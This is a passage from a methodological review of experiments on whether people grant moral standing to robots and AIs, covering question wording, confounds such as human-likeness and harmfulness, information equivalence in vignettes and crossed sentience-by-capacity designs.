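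| Rights | Should the robot have a right not to be switched off? | Protection that holds even when it is inconvenient | Concern among people who oppose new legal rights |
| Sacrifice | Should the manager save the robot or an injured person from a fire? | How much the robot counts against someone else | The standing of whichever one she leaves behind |
| Giving something up | How much of your pay would you give to keep the robot running? | Concern that survives a personal cost | Concern among people who need the money |

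The simplest measure is a question about harm. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 Americans pairs of AIs and asked which one it would be "more morally wrong for you to harm". This reveals which AI a participant would protect first, but someone who sees nothing morally wrong with harming either still has to pick one. Separate ratings from 0 to 100 would let that participant give both a zero.

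Answers about rights are harder to interpret. Harris and Anthis describe a dispute over whether "rights" is the best word for this topic, since it is ambiguous and legal and moral rights are each only one way of giving something moral consideration. A participant could care about the robot but think that courts should not be involved, while another could support a legal status for robots because it would help to settle who pays for accidents. Institutions also grant such statuses for symbolic reasons. In 2010, Paro, a care robot shaped like a seal, received an entry in a household registry in Nanto, Japan. That entry is poor evidence that anyone there thought Paro could be wronged.

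In a sacrifice dilemma, people can protect the robot only by letting someone else come to harm, so politeness is a less likely explanation of their answers. LMU's press release *Robot saved, people take the hit* describes a study in which Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and their colleagues asked participants whether they would put one individual, in some versions a robot, at risk to save a group of injured people. Participants were less willing to sacrifice human-looking robots than mechanical ones. Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that they were also less willing if the story presented the robot as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions. Many were prepared to sacrifice the injured people instead. Describing the robot as having feelings made more difference than describing it as having agency.

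That last result suggests that perceived feeling matters more, but the dilemma may have contributed to it. Participants were choosing who would get hurt, which draws attention to pain. They might have thought more about plans if they had been choosing whose project to interrupt. The injured people were also imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by siding with the robot.

Researchers can ask participants to give up something real, such as money. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. EuroScholars' *Prosocial behavior between humans and robots*, a description of a student research project, notes that people will donate money to robots, and IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?* reports that children share stickers with them. But a robot has no use for money or stickers, and a donor may be playing along or may assume that the money goes to the laboratory.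 A better test would let participants pay for something that affects the robot, such as keeping it running for another hour.

Guilt is another possible measure, but a poor one for this purpose. In Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, Marieke Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it pretends to be distressed. This pretence can also make people slightly more inclined to believe that the robot is in pain. Their guilt could therefore come from that belief, or it could be a reflex they would reject if they thought about it, like apologising to a chair.

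### Words that favour one capacity

Being cruel to someone means, roughly, making them suffer out of indifference or for pleasure. A participant who is sure that the robot can't suffer will deny that switching it off is cruel, even if she thinks the robot is entitled to finish its map. "Harm" is broader, since people can harm a reputation or a crop, but the most familiar examples of harm involve injury and pain.

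"Consent" has the opposite bias. Only a being that can understand and refuse a proposal can withhold consent, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone damaged a robot without its consent if the robot has no will of its own, even if it can feel. "Rights" is less one-sided, because some rights protect feeling, such as the right not to be tortured, and others protect people's choices, such as the rights to vote, speak and travel. The two groups of words roughly match Mogensen's distinction between concern and respect.

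A questionnaire can make one capacity seem more important than another simply by containing more questions about it. Suppose participants value feeling and autonomy equally, and each capacity adds 20 points to their answer when the question concerns it and nothing otherwise. With three questions about cruelty, which concern feeling, and one about consent, which concerns autonomy, feeling would have an average effect of 15 points and autonomy 5. One question about cruelty and three about consent would reverse the result, even though the participants' values were the same.

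In actual studies, the effects of wording are less clear. The six-item scale that Pauketat and colleagues used in their Corion studies includes an item about whether robots and AIs deserve respect and another that reads "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong". Describing Corion as autonomous clearly raised scores on this scale. In a separate experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised them by little more than half as much, and the increase was not statistically significant. The words "respect" and "consent" may have strengthened the effect of autonomy. But when the researchers later varied both capacities within the same experiment, sentience had at least as large an effect on this scale as autonomy did, so the wording did not guarantee a larger effect for autonomy.

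Researchers can also ask people how they understood a word. Ladak and colleagues gave 20 new participants the question about harm, then asked why they had chosen those AIs and what they took "harm" to mean. One worry was that people had compared the actions, such as kicking a robot and deleting a program, instead of the AIs. Most gave reasons related to the AIs themselves, and nearly half said they had picked AIs whose features made them seem more human. Participants typically understood harm as any physical or psychological damage. One definition was "to injure, inflict pain, inflict physical or mental violence."

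Ladak and colleagues conclude that people seem to have read the question as intended. With 20 people this is only a rough check, and it suggests that participants were thinking about the AI rather than the kick. It doesn't settle the question about sentience, because "inflict pain" already assumes a victim that can feel, and "seems more human" could refer to reasoning, emotion or a face. Two people who agree about what is owed to a robot that plans but feels nothing may still give different answers if one defines harm as any damage and the other defines it as inflicting pain.

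The same question about the parcel-sorting robot could take three forms:

- **"Would it be cruel to the robot to switch it off?"** This tests whether participants think that the robot would suffer, or at least that the manager would be ignoring its suffering. People who value only its plans should say no.
- **"Would it be wrong to switch the robot off without its consent?"** This tests whether participants think that the robot's refusal has authority. People who worry only about pain should say no if they believe that the shutdown is painless.
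- **"Leaving aside the effects on everyone else, would switching the robot off wrong the robot itself?"** This tests for moral standing without naming a reason for it.

The third version is the best main question for a four-cell experiment because its wording doesn't favor either capacity. Few people talk about "wronging" a robot, but a short explanation with an everyday example, such as the smashed cup, could help. The other two versions are useful as additional questions. If autonomy raises scores on the consent question but doesn't change scores on the cruelty question, participants probably aren't treating autonomy just as a sign of suffering. This inference isn't certain, since someone may think a refusal is worth respecting only if it comes from a being with feelings.

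### Reasons that have nothing to do with the machine's standing

A participant can say that destroying the robot would be wrong without thinking that the robot matters for its own sake. They may object because the robot is expensive, because its owner is fond of it, or because destroying it would be bad for the person who does it. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue that people form something like social relationships with robots, and that the habits they develop in these relationships can corrupt their character. They conclude that robots deserve moral consideration, but their argument works even if nothing can be good or bad for a robot. Harris and Anthis also use "moral consideration" in a sense that doesn't have to involve intrinsic value. A study can therefore measure moral consideration accurately without showing much about whether participants think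 robots have moral standing.

Control questions can remove these reasons one at a time:

- **Property:** "Suppose the robot has no owner and no resale value. Would it still be wrong to destroy it?"
- **The owner's feelings:** "Suppose the owner would not mind and will never find out. Would it still be wrong?"
- **Character:** "Suppose the manager destroys a decoy that plays recorded pleas, believing that it is the real robot. Would that be just as wrong?"

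The manager shows the same callousness and reinforces the same habit whether she destroys the real robot or the decoy, so if participants think that destroying the real robot is worse, something other than her character must explain the difference. The decoy should cost as much as the robot, because otherwise the difference in property value could explain their answers. Having lightning destroy the robot would be an easier way to rule out the manager's character, but it would also remove any disrespect for the robot's choices. Participants who think that we owe robots only respect could then say that the lightning wronged nobody, and the researcher would mistake them for people who think that the robot has no standing.

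Control questions can also accidentally suggest that the robot has feelings. Saying that nobody owns the robot or would miss it is meant to rule out harm to an owner, but it may make the robot sound lonely and readers feel sorrier for it. Researchers could instead ask participants to show for whose sake the act is wrong by dividing 100 points among the robot, its owner, the person who destroys it and society. This avoids adding strange details to the story but relies on people knowing their own reasons. Using both methods would be safer because they have different weaknesses.

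### Human-likeness, group membership and harmfulness

Features of a machine other than the capacity under study can also influence judgments of its moral standing. A robot that makes plans seems more human than one that doesn't, so participants may favour it for its resemblance to people. Nijssen's results show that appearance alone can matter. One remedy is to give the capacity to something that looks and acts unlike a person, such as a swarm of small machines that plans collectively.

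Group membership can outweigh capacities. *Humans First* gives the clearest numbers, although it covers attitudes to animals and extraterrestrials rather than robots or AI systems. In the first study, 250 participants read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans with either lower or higher mental capacities, and decided who should get a life-saving medicine. When both had higher capacities, 78.0% favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had higher capacities than the human, 66.0% still favoured the human and 13.6% favoured the chimpanzee. The second study, with 253 participants, added humans and chimpanzees with typical human capacities or greater ones. The proportion favouring the human was 85.0% when the human had greater capacities, 70.0% when they were equal, and 53.3% when the chimpanzee had greater capacities.

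Participants therefore gave weight to capacities, but usually gave more to species. Caviola and colleagues also compared members of the same species in the first study. Between two chimpanzees, 48.0% of participants favoured the one with higher capacities and 0.8% favoured the other, although the researchers had said that all the individuals were equally capable of pain and suffering. This result may not show that people value capacities other than sentience, because the higher level included complex feelings such as grief and guilt as well as planning and some language. Participants may have been responding to a richer emotional life.

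When a dilemma sets a robot against a human, people will tend to favor the human. If nearly everyone saves the human, the robot's capacities can have little effect on the results. Choosing the human also doesn't show that people give the robot low moral standing, since parents who would save their own child first do not think that other children matter less.

Another *Humans First* study suggests a way around this. Its 214 participants judged whom a rescuer should save when the choice was between a human and a Bredlan, a member of a second imaginary species, with equally advanced minds. When the rescuer was human, 48.1% said the human should come first. When the rescuer was an Atlan, who belonged to neither side, only 18.2% did, and 71.8% said the Atlan should flip a coin. Experimenters could also use an outside rescuer in studies of robots, or ask people to choose between two robots that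 differ only in the capacity under study.

Labels may matter even between two groups of outsiders. Participants rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans as about equally human-like and similar in mental capacity, but were more willing to harm the monkeys. They also saw monkeys much more as animals (6.50 out of 7, compared with 4.28 for Atlans). Words such as "robot", "program" and "artificial being" may also carry different associations, so every version of a story should use the same word. Kuster and Swiderska (2020) note in *Seeing the mind of robots* that social distance and perceived similarity affect how much humanness people grant even to other humans.

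Harmfulness is a particular problem for studies of agency, because a machine that can act on its own can also do damage. Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argue in *Cruel nature* that earlier work on moral standing covered only intelligence and the capacity for pleasure and pain, and left out whether a being has a harmful or benevolent disposition. They found that harmfulness lowered an animal's moral standing independently of those two capacities. The effect depended mainly on the animal's harmful disposition and came largely from concern for human welfare.

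If the same is true of machines, agency could raise and lower moral standing at once. Suppose participants give a robot 10 extra points for making its own decisions and take away 10 because they find an independent robot dangerous. The average wouldn't change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that people don't value agency. This worry is realistic because describing Corion as autonomous also raised the belief that AI is harmful by 0.28 standard deviations.

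Researchers can deal with this by making the robot equally harmless in every version of the story and checking that participants believed it. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, a survey of 300 Americans, used separate questions for realistic threats and threats to identity, and an experiment could do the same. But correcting for harmfulness with agency ratings alone would be risky. In the six studies reported in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, harmful agents lost moral standing partly because people attributed less agency to them. A low agency rating may therefore reflect people's disapproval of the machine rather than cause it.

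### One machine, or machines in general

A well-worded question can still be about the wrong entity. Pauketat and colleagues told participants about one machine, Corion, but asked for their moral views on "robots/AIs" in general, with items such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too." The effects on beliefs about Corion were very large by the standards of psychology, but the effects on moral views were modest. The table gives both in standard deviations.

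| What the story said about Corion | Effect on belief in that capacity | Effect on overall mind ratings | Effect on deserved treatment of AIs | Effect on fairness towards AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, not non-autonomous | 3.20 | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Sentient, not non-sentient | 2.91 | 2.14 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The effects on answers to general questions about "robots/AIs" may be small because participants came to care more about Corion but not about other machines. A participant can be convinced that Corion feels pleasure and that it would be wrong to mistreat Corion, and still have no reason to change her mind about chatbots and vacuum cleaners. If she thinks of ten AIs, including Corion, when she reads "robots/AIs", and her concern for Corion alone rises by two points, her average rises by only 0.2. The effects could also be small because people believe what they read about Corion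 but care very little whether a machine is autonomous or sentient. Answers to the general questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Diluted effects take more participants to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about 25 people in each group. For a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, the researcher needs about 240 in each. The four-cell design requires even more, because it tests whether a capacity's effect is larger in robots that can feel than in robots that can't. Estimating the difference between two effects as precisely as a single effect takes about four times as many participants overall.

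Researchers can fix this by asking about the machine in the story. Pauketat and colleagues had already written a suitable scene, in which Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop working. They could have asked whether the boss treated Corion unfairly, or whether the overtime wronged Corion. Answers to the general questions, asked afterwards, would then show how much of any concern for Corion extends to other machines.

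## Describing a machine's abilities without implying that it feels

Even a question about the right machine can give misleading results if the description changes more beliefs than the researcher intended. Readers fill in what a short description leaves out. Someone who reads that a robot chooses its own goals may also conclude that it is expensive, hard to control and perhaps able to feel. If people who read about a robot without this ability don't draw the same conclusions, the researcher can't attribute a difference in moral ratings to autonomy alone.

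### Information equivalence

Political scientists have the same problem with stories about countries. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses an experiment in which participants read about a country developing nuclear weapons. The researchers told some that it was "a democracy" and others that it was "not a democracy", to test whether this affected support for attacking it. But the word "democracy" also makes people more likely to think that the country is in Europe, so its supposed location may explain any reluctance to attack it.

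Dafoe and colleagues' term for what is missing here is information equivalence. The versions of a story are information equivalent if they leave each participant with the same background beliefs, so that only the belief under study differs. Let *Z* be 1 for one version of the story and 0 for the other, and let *B* stand for a participant's background beliefs. The requirement is that, for every participant,

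*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0).

Random assignment does not ensure this, because it makes the two groups similar before they read anything, and the difference in background beliefs comes from the reading. When the requirement is not met, the difference in ratings could be larger or smaller than the effect of the belief under study, or in the opposite direction.

In a study of whether people value autonomy in machines, the most important background belief is that the machine can feel. But Dafoe and colleagues count something as background only if the attribute under study doesn't affect it in the real world. A country's form of government doesn't affect which continent it is on, but some people may think that autonomy gives a machine feelings. Researchers can let participants infer feelings from autonomy if they want to predict how the public will react to more autonomous machines, but they have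 to prevent that inference, or at least measure it, if they want to know whether people value autonomy for itself.

Dafoe and colleagues propose that readers know roughly which features go together in the world and adjust their beliefs accordingly. Nearly all the independent agents that people know are humans and other animals, so it is reasonable for them to take a robot's independence as some evidence that it feels. Researchers can detect this inference with a placebo test, which asks about a belief that should be the same in every version of a story. If the story is about a robot, they could ask whether the robot can feel pain, how much it cost and how dangerous it is. Such checks should be routine, but only 14% of the reports of scenario experiments that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

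Dafoe and colleagues also tried three remedies. Asking participants to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Specifying background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with others. Pauketat and colleagues later used a version of this remedy by specifying both Corion's autonomy and its sentience.

The remaining remedy is to have chance decide, within the story, who has the attribute. Designs like this tended to reduce differences in all background beliefs, though they raise other issues. For example, a factory could build a batch of identical robots and draw lots to decide which ones get software for setting their own tasks. Readers would then have no reason to think that the self-directed robots had better sensors or cost more to build. But they could still think that the software gives a robot feelings, because it is installed after the draw.

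### What readers inferred about Corion

Pauketat and colleagues prepared their descriptions of Corion with three pilot studies of a total of 374 Americans. In one, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In another, which used rankings, participants linked free will to both words, so the two ideas overlapped even for people who had not read about Corion. In the third, 150 people tested the draft descriptions.

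In the final versions, Corion is a new "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Participants read seven statements about it and a short example. The statements came in matched pairs, such as "acts completely independently from others in the world" and "does not act independently from others in the world". Experiment 1 varied only autonomy; 129 people read the autonomous version and 125 read the non-autonomous one. Experiment 2 varied only sentience, and 123 of its 256 new participants read the sentient version. Everyone then read the scene about Corion's unfair overtime and rated Corion's capacities from 0 to 100.

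| What the story varied | Effect on autonomy ratings | Effect on sentience ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Experiment 1) | From 11.6 to 74.7, a rise of 63 points (3.20 standard deviations) | A rise of about 30 points (1.30 standard deviations) |
| Sentience (Experiment 2) | A rise of about 37 points (1.64 standard deviations) | From 6.5 to 69.4, a rise of 63 points (2.91 standard deviations) |

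Each description changed the intended belief by 63 points, but it also changed the other belief, so neither experiment came close to information equivalence. The autonomy text changed sentience ratings nearly half as much as it changed autonomy ratings, and the sentience text changed autonomy ratings almost 60% as much as it changed sentience ratings.

Each text changed beliefs about both autonomy and sentience, so neither experiment measured the effect of one belief alone on the moral ratings. On scales from 1 to 7, the autonomy text raised ratings of deserved treatment by about 0.6 points and fairness by about 0.5, while the sentience text raised them by about 0.3 and 0.4. These estimates are too imprecise to establish which text had the larger effect. The results therefore don't show that people care at least as much about autonomy as about sentience.

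Some of the unintended inferences probably came from the examples. In the autonomous version, a breeze cooled the room and Corion turned itself on. It then "decided to change their goal" from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat, and kept reading about the world for a long time. A reader could easily infer that Corion noticed the breeze and became curious about it. In the non-autonomous version, Corion was switched off the whole time, so it could not notice anything. The versions therefore differed in whether Corion was running and seemed to perceive its surroundings, as well as in whether it directed itself. Because the sentience scale also covered sensing, part of the 30-point rise may simply show that readers understood the example.

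The sentience descriptions have a similar fault. The non-sentient Corion "does not have any sensing capacities", while the sentient one has "unlimited sensing capacities". An assistant that can't perceive the world would struggle to act independently in it, which may be one reason participants thought it less autonomous. A study meant to isolate pleasure and pain should give both versions of Corion the same sensors and vary only whether anything it detects feels good or bad.

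These inferences may not always go in the same direction. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people attributed more sentience after watching unspecified agents pursue goals on a screen, and other research in which perceived autonomy lowered attributions of pain and pleasure. Depending on the details, a description of an autonomous machine might make it seem like an animal or like an unfeeling calculator, so it is safer to measure what participants infer than to guess.

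### Mental and functional wording

Verbs such as "decided" and "wanted" may imply that a machine feels, because we usually apply them to people, who have feelings about what they decide and want. A writer can avoid them by using functional wording, which describes what the machine does without mentioning a state of mind.

| Mental wording | What readers may add | Functional wording |
|---|---|---|
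| It wants to map the building. | It would enjoy finishing the map. | It returns to the map whenever no other task is waiting. |
| It decided to change its goal. | It thought about the change and cared about the result. | It replaced its main task without an instruction. |
| It knows that the manager will switch it off. | It dreads being switched off. | It has stored the shutdown time and uses it in planning. |

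Mental words such as "wants" are short and natural, and they convey the capacity the researcher wants to study. But it is hard to say that a robot wants something without suggesting that it would be pleased to get it. On Smithies's view of desire, that suggestion is correct, so a reader who agrees with him can't consistently accept that a robot has desires but can't feel.

Functional wording avoids implying that a robot feels, but it may fail to convey agency. A robot that "replaced its main task" could sound like a dishwasher moving to its next cycle. If participants show no concern for the robot, they may not value agency, or they may not have realised that the robot had any. Kagan could fairly object that the study did not test his view that agency can be enough for moral standing.

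It makes sense to test mental and functional wording on separate groups. If concern rises only under mental wording, the cause could be that people imagined the machine had feelings. A rise under functional wording as well, with no change in beliefs about pain, would be better evidence that people value agency. Pauketat and colleagues didn't compare verbs, so it's unclear how much of the increase in Corion's sentience ratings came from the word "decided" rather than from the breeze or the idea of autonomy itself.

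Researchers can test several drafts first and compare them by dividing each draft's unintended effect on beliefs about feeling by its intended effect on beliefs about autonomy. The Corion autonomy text scores about 30/63, or 0.47, if we use the full sentience scale. A lower score is better, as long as the draft still convinces people that the machine is autonomous.

### Rewriting a description

Suppose a researcher writes this about the parcel-sorting robot, and gives the comparison group only the sentence "The robot sorts parcels":

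> The robot decided that it wanted to map the whole warehouse. It loves exploring new aisles. When the manager reached for the switch, it begged her not to end its dream.

The revision could go as follows:

1. **Remove the feelings.** "Loves", "begged" and "dream" all suggest emotion. Without them, the robot decides that it wants to map the warehouse, explores new aisles and asks the manager to leave it running.
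2. **Replace the mental verbs.** "Decided that it wanted to map" becomes "set itself the task of mapping". The robot still chooses the task, but readers have less reason to imagine a longing to finish it.
3. **Put back evidence of agency.** A robot that sets itself one task might be following a simple rule. The description should add that it compares possible tasks, changes their order and can turn down an instruction.
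4. **Take the request out of the description.** A request not to be switched off can suggest fear even if the robot makes it politely. If the study needs a shutdown scene, the same scene should appear in both versions.
5. **Write a matching comparison.** The other robot should work on the same map and have made the same progress. Otherwise, participants may object to wasting a useful map.

The result is a pair of descriptions that differ mainly in who directs the work.

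> **Self-directed:** The robot sorts parcels. It also compares and ranks other possible tasks, and sometimes changes the order. Last month it set itself the task of mapping the warehouse. It can turn down an instruction that conflicts with this task. The map is two-thirds finished.

> **Staff-directed:** The robot sorts parcels. Staff also compare and rank other possible tasks for it, and sometimes change the order. Last month they assigned it to map the warehouse. It cannot refuse an instruction that conflicts with this task. The map is two-thirds finished.

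These versions may still not be information equivalent. The self-directed robot may seem more advanced, and its ability to refuse instructions may make it seem dangerous. Participants could also think it finds the map interesting, although the text doesn't mention interest. The researcher should ask about all three beliefs, and could add the same sentence about the robot's feelings to both versions.

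### What an unfamiliar species can control for

Readers interpret a description of a machine partly through associations from films, products and opinions about machines in general. An experimenter can avoid many of these associations by inventing a species. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues told 652 English-speaking adults about pairs of almost identical alien species on a distant planet. The species in each pair differed in two facts in the first experiment and in one fact in the other two. For example, one species could tell apart very similar shades of red and the other could not.

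Participants then imagined a fire in which scientists could save only one of two groups of aliens. One group always had ten aliens with the feature under study. The other group started with ten. If a participant saved the aliens with the feature, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group; otherwise, the next participant saw one fewer. Over many participants, the other group's size settled around the point where people were about equally willing to save either group. The table gives the averages from the second experiment, which had 212 participants.

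| Feature of the favoured species | Number of other aliens that counted as much as ten with the feature |
|---|---|
| Distinguishes very similar objects | 16.2 |
| Links a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Sees dirt on its face in a mirror and removes it | 12.6 |
| Has the same DNA building blocks as humans | 12.2 |
| Has eyes side by side rather than one above the other | 11.1 |
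| Has red rather than yellow blood | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs rather than five | 10.1 |
| Hides after someone catches it stealing | 9.7 |

A third experiment with 390 people supported most of these effects, but not those of having two limbs or hiding. Participants also rated how conscious each species was. Features that made a species seem more conscious generally made people more willing to save it. In the second experiment, the correlation between a feature's effect on perceived consciousness and its effect on willingness to save was 0.99 across only six features, excluding the mirror and hiding items. Including those items lowered it to 0.73. Participants saw both behaviours as signs of consciousness, but gave them less weight when choosing which species to save from the fire than the pattern for the other features would predict.

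People may not value sharp eyesight as far above self-awareness as they seem to, because Mazor and colleagues deliberately left "conscious" undefined so that participants would use their own understanding of it. Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* lists dictionary definitions that include "aware of oneself" and "deliberate; intentional". An alien that cleans its face in a mirror is conscious in the first sense, and one that hides from its neighbours is arguably conscious in the second. Participants may have given high ratings for those reasons without thinking that either behaviour showed a richer experience.

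The study also can't show that people value conscious sight apart from the ability to feel. Participants never rated pain or pleasure, so those who saved the species with finer vision may have assumed that it could suffer more. The two species designed to differ in emotional life don't settle this, because both had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. They differed only in how these feelings affected their behaviour.

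Another experiment shows why a correlation with perceived consciousness isn't enough. Mazor and colleagues told 251 participants that aliens with red, yellow and green blood were equally conscious and experienced the world in the same way. Most people saved the green-blooded aliens, who outnumbered each of the other groups by one. But of the 33 who saved a red- or yellow-blooded group, 29 chose red. Another 251 people, who were told only that the aliens' blood was the same temperature, showed a similar preference. Red blood therefore seems to attract some concern even when the story rules out a difference in consciousness, unless participants doubted that part of the story.

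The method of the alien experiments should be easier to apply to machines than their results. A researcher could invent pairs of unfamiliar machines that differ in one fact, which would remove associations with particular products, but people would still bring their general beliefs about machines. The aliens received average consciousness ratings above 70 out of 100, whereas the AIs in the survey by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues scored no higher than 17 for pain and pleasure. The alien experiments therefore mostly show what an extra ability adds to a being that already seems conscious, and provide little evidence about whether the ability would matter in something that seems to feel nothing.

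The same behaviour can also suggest different things in an alien and a robot. Distinguishing shades of red may suggest vivid experience in an animal, but an ordinary camera can record the difference. Mazor and colleagues add that people's preference for human-like biology might limit how much moral status they would ever give AI.

### How the plot changes the machine's apparent mind

Even a carefully worded description can suggest that a machine has feelings if it describes someone mistreating the machine. In a 2013 experiment by Ward, Olsen and Wegner, people thought a robot was more capable of pain when they read that someone had deliberately harmed it. One explanation is that we expect every wrong to have a victim, so we tend to imagine that the target of cruelty suffers.

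Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the test twice, with 429 and 677 participants, in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024). They described a robot called George either as able to detect and show emotions or as having no emotional abilities. In the first experiment, George's caretaker either oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. In the second, the attacker was George's creator, who was bored with maintaining it. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that George could feel pain, on a scale from 1 to 7.

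| Description of George | Experiment 1: not harmed | Experiment 1: harmed | Experiment 2: not harmed | Experiment 2: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Detects and shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 | 2.14 | 2.73 |

Harm raised the pain ratings in both experiments, but the effect was small, and most people still doubted that George could feel pain. The emotional description had a larger effect. Harm didn't increase how much mind people attributed to George overall. Among people who gave similar pain ratings, those who had read about the abuse attributed slightly less mind to George. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that some participants may have justified the abuse by denying that George had a mind, or may have first imagined a victim and then reminded themselves that George was a robot.

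Kindness can have a similar effect. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. In some versions the participant or the relative repaired it, and in others one of them only moved it to the next room. Participants who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure, attributed more moral rights to it and were more reluctant to throw it away than those who imagined moving it. Tanibe and colleagues found no such effects when the relative repaired it.

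The repair versions also said that the helper "worried about" the robot, which may have made it sound as if things could go well or badly for it. This can't be the whole explanation, since mentioning a worried relative had no effect. Perhaps people see the robot more as a being that can benefit when they imagine being concerned about it themselves. People may also be reluctant to throw away something they have just repaired, whether or not they think it can feel.

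These results matter for any test that uses a dramatic scene to measure moral concern. Pauketat and colleagues asked about Corion's mind only after participants had read about its unfair overtime, so the mistreatment may have raised Corion's sentience ratings. The scene was the same in every version, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But it could contribute if unfair treatment seems more painful for an assistant with its own goals than for one without them. Wieringa and colleagues found no clear sign that harm had a larger effect on the emotional George, but they didn't vary autonomy. A researcher could test for this effect by asking half the participants about the machine's feelings before the scene and the other half afterwards.

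## Experiments that vary sentience and another capacity independently

Readers can still guess whether an autonomous robot feels anything, however carefully researchers describe it, but researchers can leave less to guesswork by stating whether it is sentient. In a crossed design, they randomly assign each participant to read about a machine with or without the capacity under study, such as planning, and separately randomize whether that participant reads that the machine is sentient. This gives the four cells introduced earlier: neither, capacity only, sentience only and both. Participants who read that the machine plans are then no more likely than the others to read that it is sentient.

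### Which cells to compare

Let *M* be the average moral rating in a cell. The effect of the capacity in a machine that supposedly can't feel is

*M*(capacity only) − *M*(neither).

The interaction is the difference between the capacity's effect in a machine that can feel and its effect in one that can't:

[*M*(both) − *M*(sentience only)] − [*M*(capacity only) − *M*(neither)].

Researchers often start by reporting the main effect, which is the average of the capacity's effects with and without sentience. This average is a poor test of whether people value a capacity in its own right. Suppose participants care about planning only in beings that can feel, so planning adds 15 points to a sentient robot's rating and nothing to an unfeeling one's. The average effect is 7.5 points, which will be statistically significant in a large enough study. A researcher who relied on it alone would wrongly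 conclude that people value planning in its own right. The average can also be too low. If planning adds 10 points for unfeeling robots but subtracts 10 for sentient ones, perhaps because a robot that can both plan and feel seems dangerous, the average is zero.

The interaction between sentience and planning also can't replace the effect of planning in robots without sentience, because the interaction would be zero whether planning added 15 points to every robot or nothing to any of them.

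Researchers have a practical reason to prefer the average effect, since it uses all four cells and is more precise. It takes twice as many participants to estimate the effect equally precisely in the two cells without sentience. A study just large enough to detect an average effect is therefore too small to detect an effect of the same size in those two cells, which is the effect that matters most here.

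### Two cues, or two kinds of obligation

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue from a series of experiments that ordinary judgments of moral standing depend on two independent cues. They call these Experience, the capacity to feel pain and pleasure (sentience), and Agency, the complexity of cognition and lifestyle. Ladak and colleagues cite their finding that people think it more wrong to harm extraterrestrials that are more intelligent.

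If the cues affect moral standing independently, agency should raise it even in a being that feels nothing. Greater concern for intelligent aliens is not enough to show this, because readers may assume that intelligent aliens also have deeper feelings. Readers may be even more likely to assume this about aliens with a complex lifestyle, since it is hard to picture a species with friendships, rituals and art whose members enjoy none of them.

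Later research on imaginary aliens has the same limitation. In the first experiment by Mazor and colleagues, which had 50 participants, one species would keep a tool that it needed later and wait for unripe fruit to ripen, while an otherwise identical species would not. By the end, participants treated ten of the planners as worth about 13.6 of the others. Ten members of a species with more complex emotional reactions were worth only about 12 of the species they were compared with. These numbers are rough because the procedure ended before the estimates had settled. Participants also rated the planners about 11 points out of 100 more conscious, and the description did not rule out that they could suffer more.

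Sytsma and Machery also use their hypothesis to explain why philosophers disagree. Bentham and Singer belong to a tradition that emphasises pleasure and pain, while Kagan and Neely belong to one that emphasises agency. Sytsma and Machery think the two traditions reflect the two cues in everyday moral thinking.

This is plausible, but evidence about lay judgments can't establish it. Even if everyone uses both cues, that doesn't explain why a particular philosopher builds a theory on one and plays down the other. Philosophy may also influence lay judgments. Many people who have never read Bentham or Kant grew up with animal welfare laws and human rights, which philosophers helped to shape.

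Mogensen's distinction between respect and concern suggests another explanation. Perhaps philosophers and the public both respond to agency and sentience because agency grounds an obligation to leave a being's choices alone and sentience grounds an obligation to look after its welfare. A crossed experiment could help to distinguish this from the idea that agency and sentience are two cues for a single overall judgment. If they are, each should affect answers to questions about both cruelty and consent. If agency affects only the consent question and sentience mainly the cruelty question, people are probably recognising two kinds of obligation.

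### Robots that think and robots that feel

Ladak and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Minha Lee and colleagues as evidence that people give robots more moral consideration if the robots can feel, but not if they can think and reflect. Lee and colleagues varied the two abilities independently. They told participants that a robot had either simple artificial intelligence or a state-of-the-art system capable of sophisticated logical thinking and of reasoning about how its behaviour affected people's emotions. They also said either that the robot felt emotions and reacted to those of others, or that it did neither.

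In the main experiment, 226 people in the United States had up to six minutes to negotiate with a robot over clocks, records, paintings and lamps. The robot's messages and facial expressions matched its description. Afterwards, the average moral standing score was 4.03 for robots described as able to feel and 3.08 for robots described as unable to feel, a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. The ability to think had no significant average effect on this score.

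That null result is weak evidence that thinking doesn't matter. Autonomy produced an average effect of about 0.24 standard deviations in the largest Corion experiment, and a study of this size would detect a true effect that large somewhat less than half the time. All the robots also bargained in the same way, so participants saw the supposedly simple robot pursue its interests as skilfully as the advanced one.

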